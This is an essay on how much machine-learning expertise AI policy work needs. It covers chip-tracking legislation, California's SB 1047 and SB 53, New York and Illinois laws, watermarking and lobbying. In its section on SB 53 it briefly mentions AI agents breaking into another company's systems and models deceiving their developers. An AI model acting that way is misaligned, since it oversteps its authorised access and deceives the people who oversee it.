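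Congress had been more ambitious at first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, changes the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It also seems to delete planned studies of "workload verification", a form of usage reporting, and of ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function. Huizenga's June version also loosens the reporting rule, so that it "may include" a duty to report, whereas the March rule "includes" one. It also lets the department waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they burden American competitiveness too much and other conditions are met.

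Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the defence bill with minimal changes, but they had not yet released the final text.

### Whether it can work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor, said in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November that Nvidia's own staff had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he admitted they "never put anything in writing" and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

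Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence by itself. But he was well placed to understand Nvidia's answer. Reuters reports that he is a former particle physicist who designed chips, and S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) calls him the only physicist with a PhD in Congress. His technical skills, which are adjacent to ML, let him judge for himself whether the answer made sense without needing ML expertise. A lawyer could have asked the same question with an engineer's help.

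Nvidia provided better evidence on 30 November, when it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms the identity and location of their chips, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre processors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says software location checks already work in prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips.

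Tracking the chips of a cooperative customer is feasible. The industry's doubts are more reasonable when the customer is a smuggler or the system has to cover every exported chip. If a system covered four million chips, roughly Nvidia's data-centre shipments for 2023, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each month, someone would have to investigate 4,000 false alarms a month. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more federal employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, so companies would have to resolve most of the alarms before they reached the government.

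Trade associations want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove it at that scale without deploying it. A gradual start would partly satisfy both sides, and Huizenga's text allows one by letting the department set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Cost is a weaker objection. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports CSET's September finding that pings are the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review's judgement that they are the hardest to evade.

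### Periodic is not random

In November the blogger Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, which could mean inspections on a known date. A company that knows the date can move the evidence beforehand, a problem with the audits that has nothing to do with electronics. Rehman claims no experience in law and bases the argument on nuclear inspections, which include both scheduled and unannounced visits.

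The criticism is sound, because a company that knows the inspection dates can have its chips back for each visit. If the chips are gone for 90 days of the year, an inspector who comes on one random day has about a 25% chance of finding them missing, and four random visits raise that to about 68%. But "periodic" doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its rule without a change to the bill.

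Unannounced inspections would still have weaknesses. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that smugglers in one American case allegedly fooled inspectors with "dummy servers" and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. It also reports that Nvidia and its customer Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason not to find anything. An independent inspector could ask each machine to sign a random number, which a dummy without the right key couldn't do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

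Rehman also objects to the long deadlines and to letting the department choose whether to keep a register of exported chips, which could later help verify a treaty. Finding these problems took careful reading and some knowledge of how inspections work, so an ML researcher would have had no advantage.

### Back doors and new points of attack

A back door is a hidden way around a system's normal security. Nvidia said in August 2025 that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. An AT&T researcher found a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

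The comparison with Clipper is fairly weak for a delay check. Clipper was supposed to let officials read private messages, whereas a chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location but nothing about its owner's work. The check also doesn't have to be secret or let anyone control the chip. The Center's broader worry about vulnerabilities is more serious, because any firmware that responds to outside messages gives attackers another place to look for bugs. Data centres cut off from the internet for security couldn't respond to pings, so they would need audits.

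The objection is much stronger for expiring licences. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who shut down the licensing service could eventually stop law-abiding data centres. Foster still plans to propose a law in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

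To address these fears, Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft had only "undermine". A lawyer would notice that not directing the department to do something is different from forbidding it, and that "meaningfully" leaves room for argument. A security engineer would see that ruling out hardware changes makes the scheme depend on how well today's chips protect their keys.

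### Which skills decide

Huizenga's text directs the department to consult experts in software, firmware, hardware security, cybersecurity, privacy, export compliance, national security and advanced AI. Hands-on ML skill is almost unnecessary for a location check, because the chip does the same thing in the check whether it is training a language model or sitting idle. The check depends on firmware and hardware security engineers to protect the key, and on network engineers to place the servers and interpret the delays. If any of them made a serious mistake, the check could keep reporting that every chip was in the right place even when some were not.

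ML skill becomes important when a mechanism has to respond to what the chip is doing. Usage reporting has to distinguish training from other work, which power readings alone can't do. The effect of limits on linking chips is harder to judge, because a developer could join many groups of 256 chips with ordinary network cables and redesign the training to cope with the slower connections. A chip engineer can enforce the limit, but estimating how much it would hinder a determined developer requires someone who has trained models over slow links.

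## Drafting legislation

Two California bills on frontier AI are a good test of how much ML knowledge a drafter needs, because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed the second, the much narrower SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

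### Where errors get in

A bill starts with someone's goal. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that propose or promote it are its sponsors. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Legislative counsel, the legislature's lawyers, turn the goal into statutory language. The text has to define its terms, set out duties, name an enforcer and penalties, and identify any choices it leaves to an agency. Committees then hear supporters and opponents, and the author accepts amendments to win votes or reduce opposition.

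Errors in definitions do the most damage, because duties and penalties depend on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required anyone running a large computing cluster to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The bill defined such a cluster partly by a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. About 25,000 H100 chips would reach that capacity, going by the highest figure on the chip's datasheet. Halving that figure, as Clark recommends for training, raises the number of chips to about 51,000. Someone who had worked with the chips would ask which speed to use, but a lawyer would see the threshold as precise.

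The bill's fine-tuning provisions probably contain a drafting error. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Models with smaller changes were apparently meant to count as "covered model derivatives" and remain the original developer's responsibility. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives included only those whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP *and* cost more than $10 million. At the prices Clark assumed, $10 million buys about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the clause as written covered only fine-tuning that used between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have excluded a copy whose safeguards somebody had removed for $1,000.

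A careful lawyer could have noticed that the cost condition excluded the cheapest cases, and an ML adviser would have known that those cases mattered most. This mistake might have done little harm, because another clause required developers to explain how they tested for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, however little it cost.

Repeated amendments make such slips more likely. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions of SB 1047 between May and August 2024, the last dated six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

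Errors also get into the summaries that legislators may read instead of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, describes SB 1047's training threshold as a number of operations *per second*, although SB 1047 correctly used a total number of operations. Fortune had made the same mistake about the European threshold.

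### The two California bills compared

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a compute threshold that cost over $100 million to train, plus large fine-tunes of them | Those above the same compute threshold, with the heaviest duties only for high-revenue developers |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
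| Before training | Cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol | No separate duty; large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Before release | Test the model, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and don't release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
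| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Changing the threshold | An agency issues regulations, which an expert board must approve | A department makes recommendations to the legislature |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm or imminent danger, and 30% for later ones; damages also possible | Up to $1 million per violation |

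The change in duties matters more than the change in definitions. SB 1047 used the language of negligence law, so a court would have decided whether a developer took "reasonable care", partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company would also have needed tests good enough to estimate a model's risk in order to obey the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

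SB 53 avoids that problem by letting each large developer describe its own methods in a framework. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its framework, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This approach makes the law easier to apply while testing is immature, but it gives companies a reason to promise little.

SB 53 also has a lower maximum penalty, at $1 million per violation. If a model's training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. But SB 1047 reserved that penalty for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 allows penalties for a missing document. It takes legal expertise, but no ML expertise, to notice that SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose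 incidents.

### Technical and political objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom made two objections that sound technical. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

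SB 53 addresses neither of Newsom's two objections to SB 1047. It keeps the compute threshold, and its rules don't depend on where people use a model. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would even have fewer duties than under SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so the two objections can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. He had also worried about curtailing innovation, and SB 53 requires much less of companies.

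Governor Gavin Newsom got the expert study he wanted, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They drew on computer scientists such as Percy Liang and Dawn Song, as well as policy and legal scholars. Anka Reuel, whose surveys set out the case for technical work, helped write the report.

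SB 53 follows some of their advice. They wanted policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. The law therefore counts "expert-level assistance" with weapons as a risk but excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and the law has a channel for both developers and the public.

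But several late changes went against the advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. One removed the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030, despite the experts' emphasis on outside evaluation. Another raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Chayes and colleagues had cautioned against general tests of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek could build influential and risky models. Business groups quoted that caution in their letter on the bill, which also asked for lower penalties and more time to correct violations.

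Political bargaining also changed a technical definition. SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 generally requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The committee describes this kind of narrowing as another concession to opponents. A security engineer would object that nobody can recall stolen weights, so the state needs to know before anyone is hurt. The clause on loss of control has the same limit, so it wouldn't require a report if agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but injured nobody. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might require one, depending on what had happened.

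Other numbers in the bill reflect value judgements. An earlier draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. Knowing how models work wouldn't help anyone choose between those figures.

Most of the weakening between SB 1047 and SB 53 looks political, even where it also made the law technically simpler. Anthropic's letter of support combines political and technical considerations, praising disclosure as an alternative to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. ML knowledge was useful for working out what each concession would give up, but it couldn't help Wiener predict which ones would satisfy the governor.

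### Skill at passing laws

Before the September amendments, SB 53 had already passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly committee 10 to 0. Wiener therefore seems to have needed the concessions more to calm opponents and secure the governor's signature than to win legislators' votes. He also drew on the governor's own experts, whose report the bill cites in its opening findings. Judging when a bill that looks safe still needs concessions is a political skill.

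Political scientists have tried to measure this skill in the U.S. Congress. Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's Legislative Effectiveness Score tracks each member's bills through five stages, from introduction to becoming law, and gives substantial bills more weight than ceremonial ones. Committee chairs and members of the majority party tend to score higher. Volden and Wiseman also found, with Jesse Crosson and Geoffrey Lorenz, that House members with more experienced legislative staff tended to be more effective.

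None of this work concerns AI. The staff's contribution is also hard to separate from the member's, since a good legislator may attract experienced staff. And members score higher for getting a bill through even if its definitions are poor, so the score doesn't measure the quality of the drafting.

### New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, but Governor Kathy Hochul still wrote, when she signed the bill in December 2025, that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

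New York's governor agreed changes to the RAISE Act with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Copying a tested text takes much less machine learning knowledge than writing the definitions from scratch. It also avoids many new drafting errors, though it carries over the existing ones.

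Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, sponsored by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other states. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which was one of SB 53's sponsors, helped shape the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

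The main difference is that Illinois requires the annual audits that California dropped. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection has a sound technical basis, because careful testers can disagree a lot about the same model. But Illinois limits the problem by asking auditors mainly to check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. Wisor pointed out that a company could therefore follow a weak framework perfectly, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

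Judging the quality of a promised test still takes hands-on ML skill. SB 315 requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

### Watermarking as a test of ML literacy

A watermark is a signal hidden in AI output so that software can later recognise it. Jamie B used watermarking to argue that policy people need to read only slightly beyond the basics, so watermarking is a fair test of whether ML literacy is enough for someone drafting legislation.

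Governments have asked for watermarks in different ways. President Biden's 2023 order called for work on standards and techniques for labelling synthetic content. California's SB 942, which Governor Newsom signed shortly before vetoing SB 1047, requires detectable watermarks in AI-generated images, video and audio, according to Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024). The EU AI Act also covers text, but requires marking methods to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

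One well-known method for text shows why such caution makes sense. Before a model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. It then nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers notice little or nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary human writing, about 100 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of

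√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If 140 of the 200 tokens are favoured, the count is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, so chance is a very poor explanation. If someone rewords the text so thoroughly that half of it no longer carries the signal, the expected count falls to 120 (70 from the intact half and 50 by chance from the rest). A school that treated a count of 120 or more as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse nearly 30 students for every 10,000 honest essays of that length.

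Watermarks can't help identify content that was never marked, and a person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the marking software. Reuel and colleagues described significant progress in watermarking by 2024, but better watermarks can't solve this problem, so it still limits what a watermarking law can achieve in 2026.

A drafter who had read a few papers carefully would know not to promise voters that a watermarking law will expose every deepfake, and could limit the watermarking duty to what a company's own system produces. ML literacy is therefore enough to draft this kind of clause, but not to judge whether a particular company's watermark meets the standard. That requires someone to crop the images, compress the audio, reword the text and measure how often the mark survives.

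SB 1047 contained a related, similarly qualified duty. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could reliably trace a model's actions back to that model. Because of the qualification, developers would not have had to do the impossible, but a court would have had to decide, with expert witnesses, what was possible at the time.

### Leaving the technical choice to an agency

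Drafters who lack machine learning expertise can write a broad statute and delegate the technical details to an agency. The agency can then update the rules without a new law, but it needs the expertise the drafters lacked.

Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, starting by January 2027. If the agency had missed that first deadline, the thresholds in the bill would have stayed in force. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations. Its seats included two for academics with AI expertise, one for a member of the AI industry, and one each for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The industry seat might have been awkward to fill, because no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

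Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The Department of Technology can recommend new ones, and must consider whether developers could tell in advance if a definition covered them and whether outsiders could verify that. Both are good questions that a generalist could ask. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Without that power, correcting an outdated threshold requires another bill and possibly another round of bargaining with the same opponents.

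Other parts of SB 53 still depend on agency expertise. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. The law sets no technical qualifications for the staff who read them. An emergency manager without machine learning expertise might not realise that a company's reassuring summary relied on a test that failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

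New York delegates more to its regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. If the office hires people who have tested models, it could turn vague duties into useful requirements and update them as methods improve. Otherwise, companies will know more than their regulator about what the rules should require, and the technical problem the legislature passed to the office will remain unsolved.

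## Building coalitions and lobbying

A well-drafted bill still needs support to pass. Lobbyists try to persuade officials on behalf of a client or cause, while coalition-builders get groups with different aims to ask for the same thing. Both have to find those groups, learn what each would give up, count votes, and wait for a time when officials would find it hard to refuse.

In the U.S. Congress that moment is often a "must-pass" bill, to which members attach measures that might fail alone. The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), is often used this way because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. One technology lobbyist called it "the last train leaving the station" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein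 in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. That is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors wanted relief from dozens of differing state rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the clause.

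Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions that mainly concern the budget. A ban on state AI laws isn't obviously related to the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz made it a condition for states to receive new federal broadband money. He needed knowledge of Senate procedure to do this, but no machine learning expertise.

The opponents had little else in common:

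| Opponent | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Tennessee, her state, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Distrust of large technology companies |
| 17 Republican governors | States' right to make their own laws |
| 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Consumer protection laws that they enforce |
| Child-safety groups | State laws on harmful chatbots and AI-generated abuse images |
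| Senate Democrats | Consumer protection, and the threat to broadband money |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Ten years is too long when AI changes so fast |

Only Amodei's reason depends on how AI is developing, and a regular newspaper reader could have supplied it.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Democrats and their allies held the other 47 and needed at least four Republican votes to remove the clause, because a tie would have failed. Cruz tried to keep Blackburn's support with a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It also exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety advocates objected that this condition could cancel out the exemption, since nearly any law that protects children from chatbots places a burden on them. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and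 joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole clause.

In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the clause, because those who could see they had lost had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, and Blackburn's change of mind probably decided it. If the clause had survived, it could have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

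The industry tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, this time through the defence bill and with the support of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the proposal.

### How the Gain AI Act lost

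Nvidia and the White House had more success that week against the Gain AI Act, another proposed addition to the same bill. The proposal, by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

According to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, Banks had assembled a coalition that included China hawks, AI safety advocates, and Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted to get chips ahead of Chinese rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* shows how advocates pitched the bill to Republican senators. It presents the bill as a way to put America first and notes that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about a year ahead. The Senate passed its version of the defence bill with the measure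 included in October 2025.

Sacks had been urging Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act since September. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) says the administration feared the bill would hurt its plan to flood world markets with American technology. Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American buyers of chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) says the bill would also speed up China's own efforts and keep American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. An economist would be more useful than an ML engineer for judging most of these claims.

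Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the Capitol on 3 December, the same day news broke that negotiators had left the measure out. Eastland reports that Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Banks was not a neutral source, but the sum is plausible because it is only about 0.03% of the $17 billion Nvidia earned from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

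The White House and its industry allies lost one fight over the defence bill and won another within days. Both times, the side opposing an addition won. Several congressional leaders have to approve any addition to the final text, so an opponent may need to persuade only one of them to refuse.

### The chip bills a year later

In 2026 three bills got past all those leaders. The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's new bill, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check for diverted chips. The Match Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

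Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose consent the three bills needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland, and negotiators then expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

The most visible change since 2025 was a scandal at Nvidia. In late October 2026 the press reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Investigators were already looking into whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, though the company says it follows the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), acknowledged a relationship with her and resigned on 12 November. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its directors.

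An advocate quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* said that backing Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House politically. Democrats had just won both chambers, partly by campaigning against the AI industry. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* says that the spy allegations and the election gave new momentum to bills restricting China's access to chips, and that the White House's alliance with Nvidia had helped to stall earlier ones.

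Technical knowledge changed much less. In May 2025, seven months before Gain AI failed, Bill Foster said that the technology to track chips was readily available. Independent experts agreed in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The evidence improved in 2026, when CSET studied the options and Nvidia began requiring some foreign customers to use its tracking software. But better tracking can't explain why the Overwatch and Match Acts advanced at the same time, because neither depends on it. A more likely cause is something that helped all three bills, such as the collapse of Nvidia's political protection.

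The comparison is imperfect because Gain AI was a different kind of bill, and a House committee had already approved all three newer bills earlier in the year, before the scandal. Evidence of smuggling had also grown. Huang and Nvidia had denied that any was taking place until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025. This important new evidence came from criminal investigators. The scandal probably helped most at the final step, when the White House would normally press leaders to remove provisions.

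An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing restricted machines already in China. The December version lets them do so with American permission. A lobbyist can tell that this concession will calm an ally, but a chip engineer is needed to estimate how long the machines would keep working without their maker's technicians. A sponsor who doesn't get that estimate may concede the bill's most valuable clause.

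Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the Overwatch Act as a permanent ban, while Eastland describes a block of at least 18 months. Either negotiators shortened the ban, or the two accounts refer to different clauses.

Another possible trade had no technical content. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected a deal in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

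### What clients pay lobbyists for

Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists before Huang testified in December, according to Lau and colleagues. The company already knew its own chips, but it needed people whom the incoming majority would listen to.

Two studies suggest that this is typical. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) combined American lobbying disclosures from 1999 to 2008 with lobbyists' campaign donations and politicians' committee assignments, treating a donation as a sign that a lobbyist knew the politician. When politicians changed committees, lobbyists who knew them tended to follow them to the new issues. This is what we should expect from lobbyists who sell access. If a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, a lobbyist who sold knowledge of health policy should stay with health.

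Bertrand and colleagues also found that politicians of both parties listened to a group of specialists, so expertise had some value. But connections earned lobbyists a premium more consistently.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), isolates the value of a connection more neatly. It compares the revenue lobbyists generated before and after a member of Congress they had once worked for left office. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so a drop in revenue suggests that clients were paying for the connection. Revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year, when a lobbyist's former boss left the Senate. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. For former aides to House members, the drop was smaller and less certain.

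The other 76% of the revenue remained. Some of it may have been payment for expertise, but it may equally have come from other friendships or from knowing how Congress works. Both studies measure what lobbyists do and earn, not whether they change laws, and a scientist who testifies for free doesn't appear in the revenue figures. "Expertise" in this research means specialising in a policy area, so neither study tests whether an ML engineer would make a good lobbyist. They do show that clients pay for political connections, which an engineer usually lacks.

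### Scientists and employees as messengers

Technical people also get a hearing because of their position or reputation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has briefed members of Congress. These examples do not by themselves show that persuasion needs ML skill.

As with Coxon's resignation, though, the credential matters more than the skill. If 1,100 equally skilled engineers from banks and supermarkets had signed the same letter, it would have had much less effect. The signatures matter because the signatories work inside the companies, may know things outsiders don't, and have something to lose.

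Generalists can borrow a technical expert's credibility. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie praises AI Safety Connect, a group that runs large side events at the international AI summits. It invited officials to hear Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and Segerie says some left shaken. The organisers needed to know how to get policymakers to attend, while Yampolskiy supplied the credentials and the alarming estimate. The shaken officials may not have been persuaded, though, and such an extreme figure may put others off.

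Experiments on other contested subjects suggest that telling people scientists agree has only a modest effect on what they believe. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. These messages raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but raised their own belief in the facts by only about 0.12 standard deviations. The effect could be weaker for AI, because prominent scientists disagree in public about how dangerous it is.

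Face-to-face conversation doesn't change minds much either. Segerie cites research on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers talk with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes, and puts the average change in attitude at 0.08 standard deviations. That would move the median person to about the 53rd percentile. He concludes that one meeting with a minister's aide achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people they respect. Voters are a poor stand-in for ministers' aides, who may know more and have party instructions to follow. But if he is even roughly right, a campaign needs someone who can arrange repeated meetings more than it needs a better argument.

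ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign against superintelligence, has run a similar campaign in the Canadian Parliament with only one person. Someone working alone has to spend most of the day getting meetings and following them up, leaving little time for hands-on ML work. ML literacy would still help them answer legislators' awkward questions.

### Ordinary members

A few well-connected advisers can be outspent. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety advocates can't match that power unless they ally with organised constituencies of people worried about jobs, surveillance, their children or a data centre next door. The article describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026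 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, with signs about superintelligence.

AI safety governance is a tiny field compared with the climate movement, which it is often told to imitate. Segerie counts about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people in AI safety governance, while the Climate Action Network alone links more than 2,500 organisations.

Leicht, who also worries about AI money in politics, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints to drop extinction risk, which ranked last among the public's AI worries in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer.

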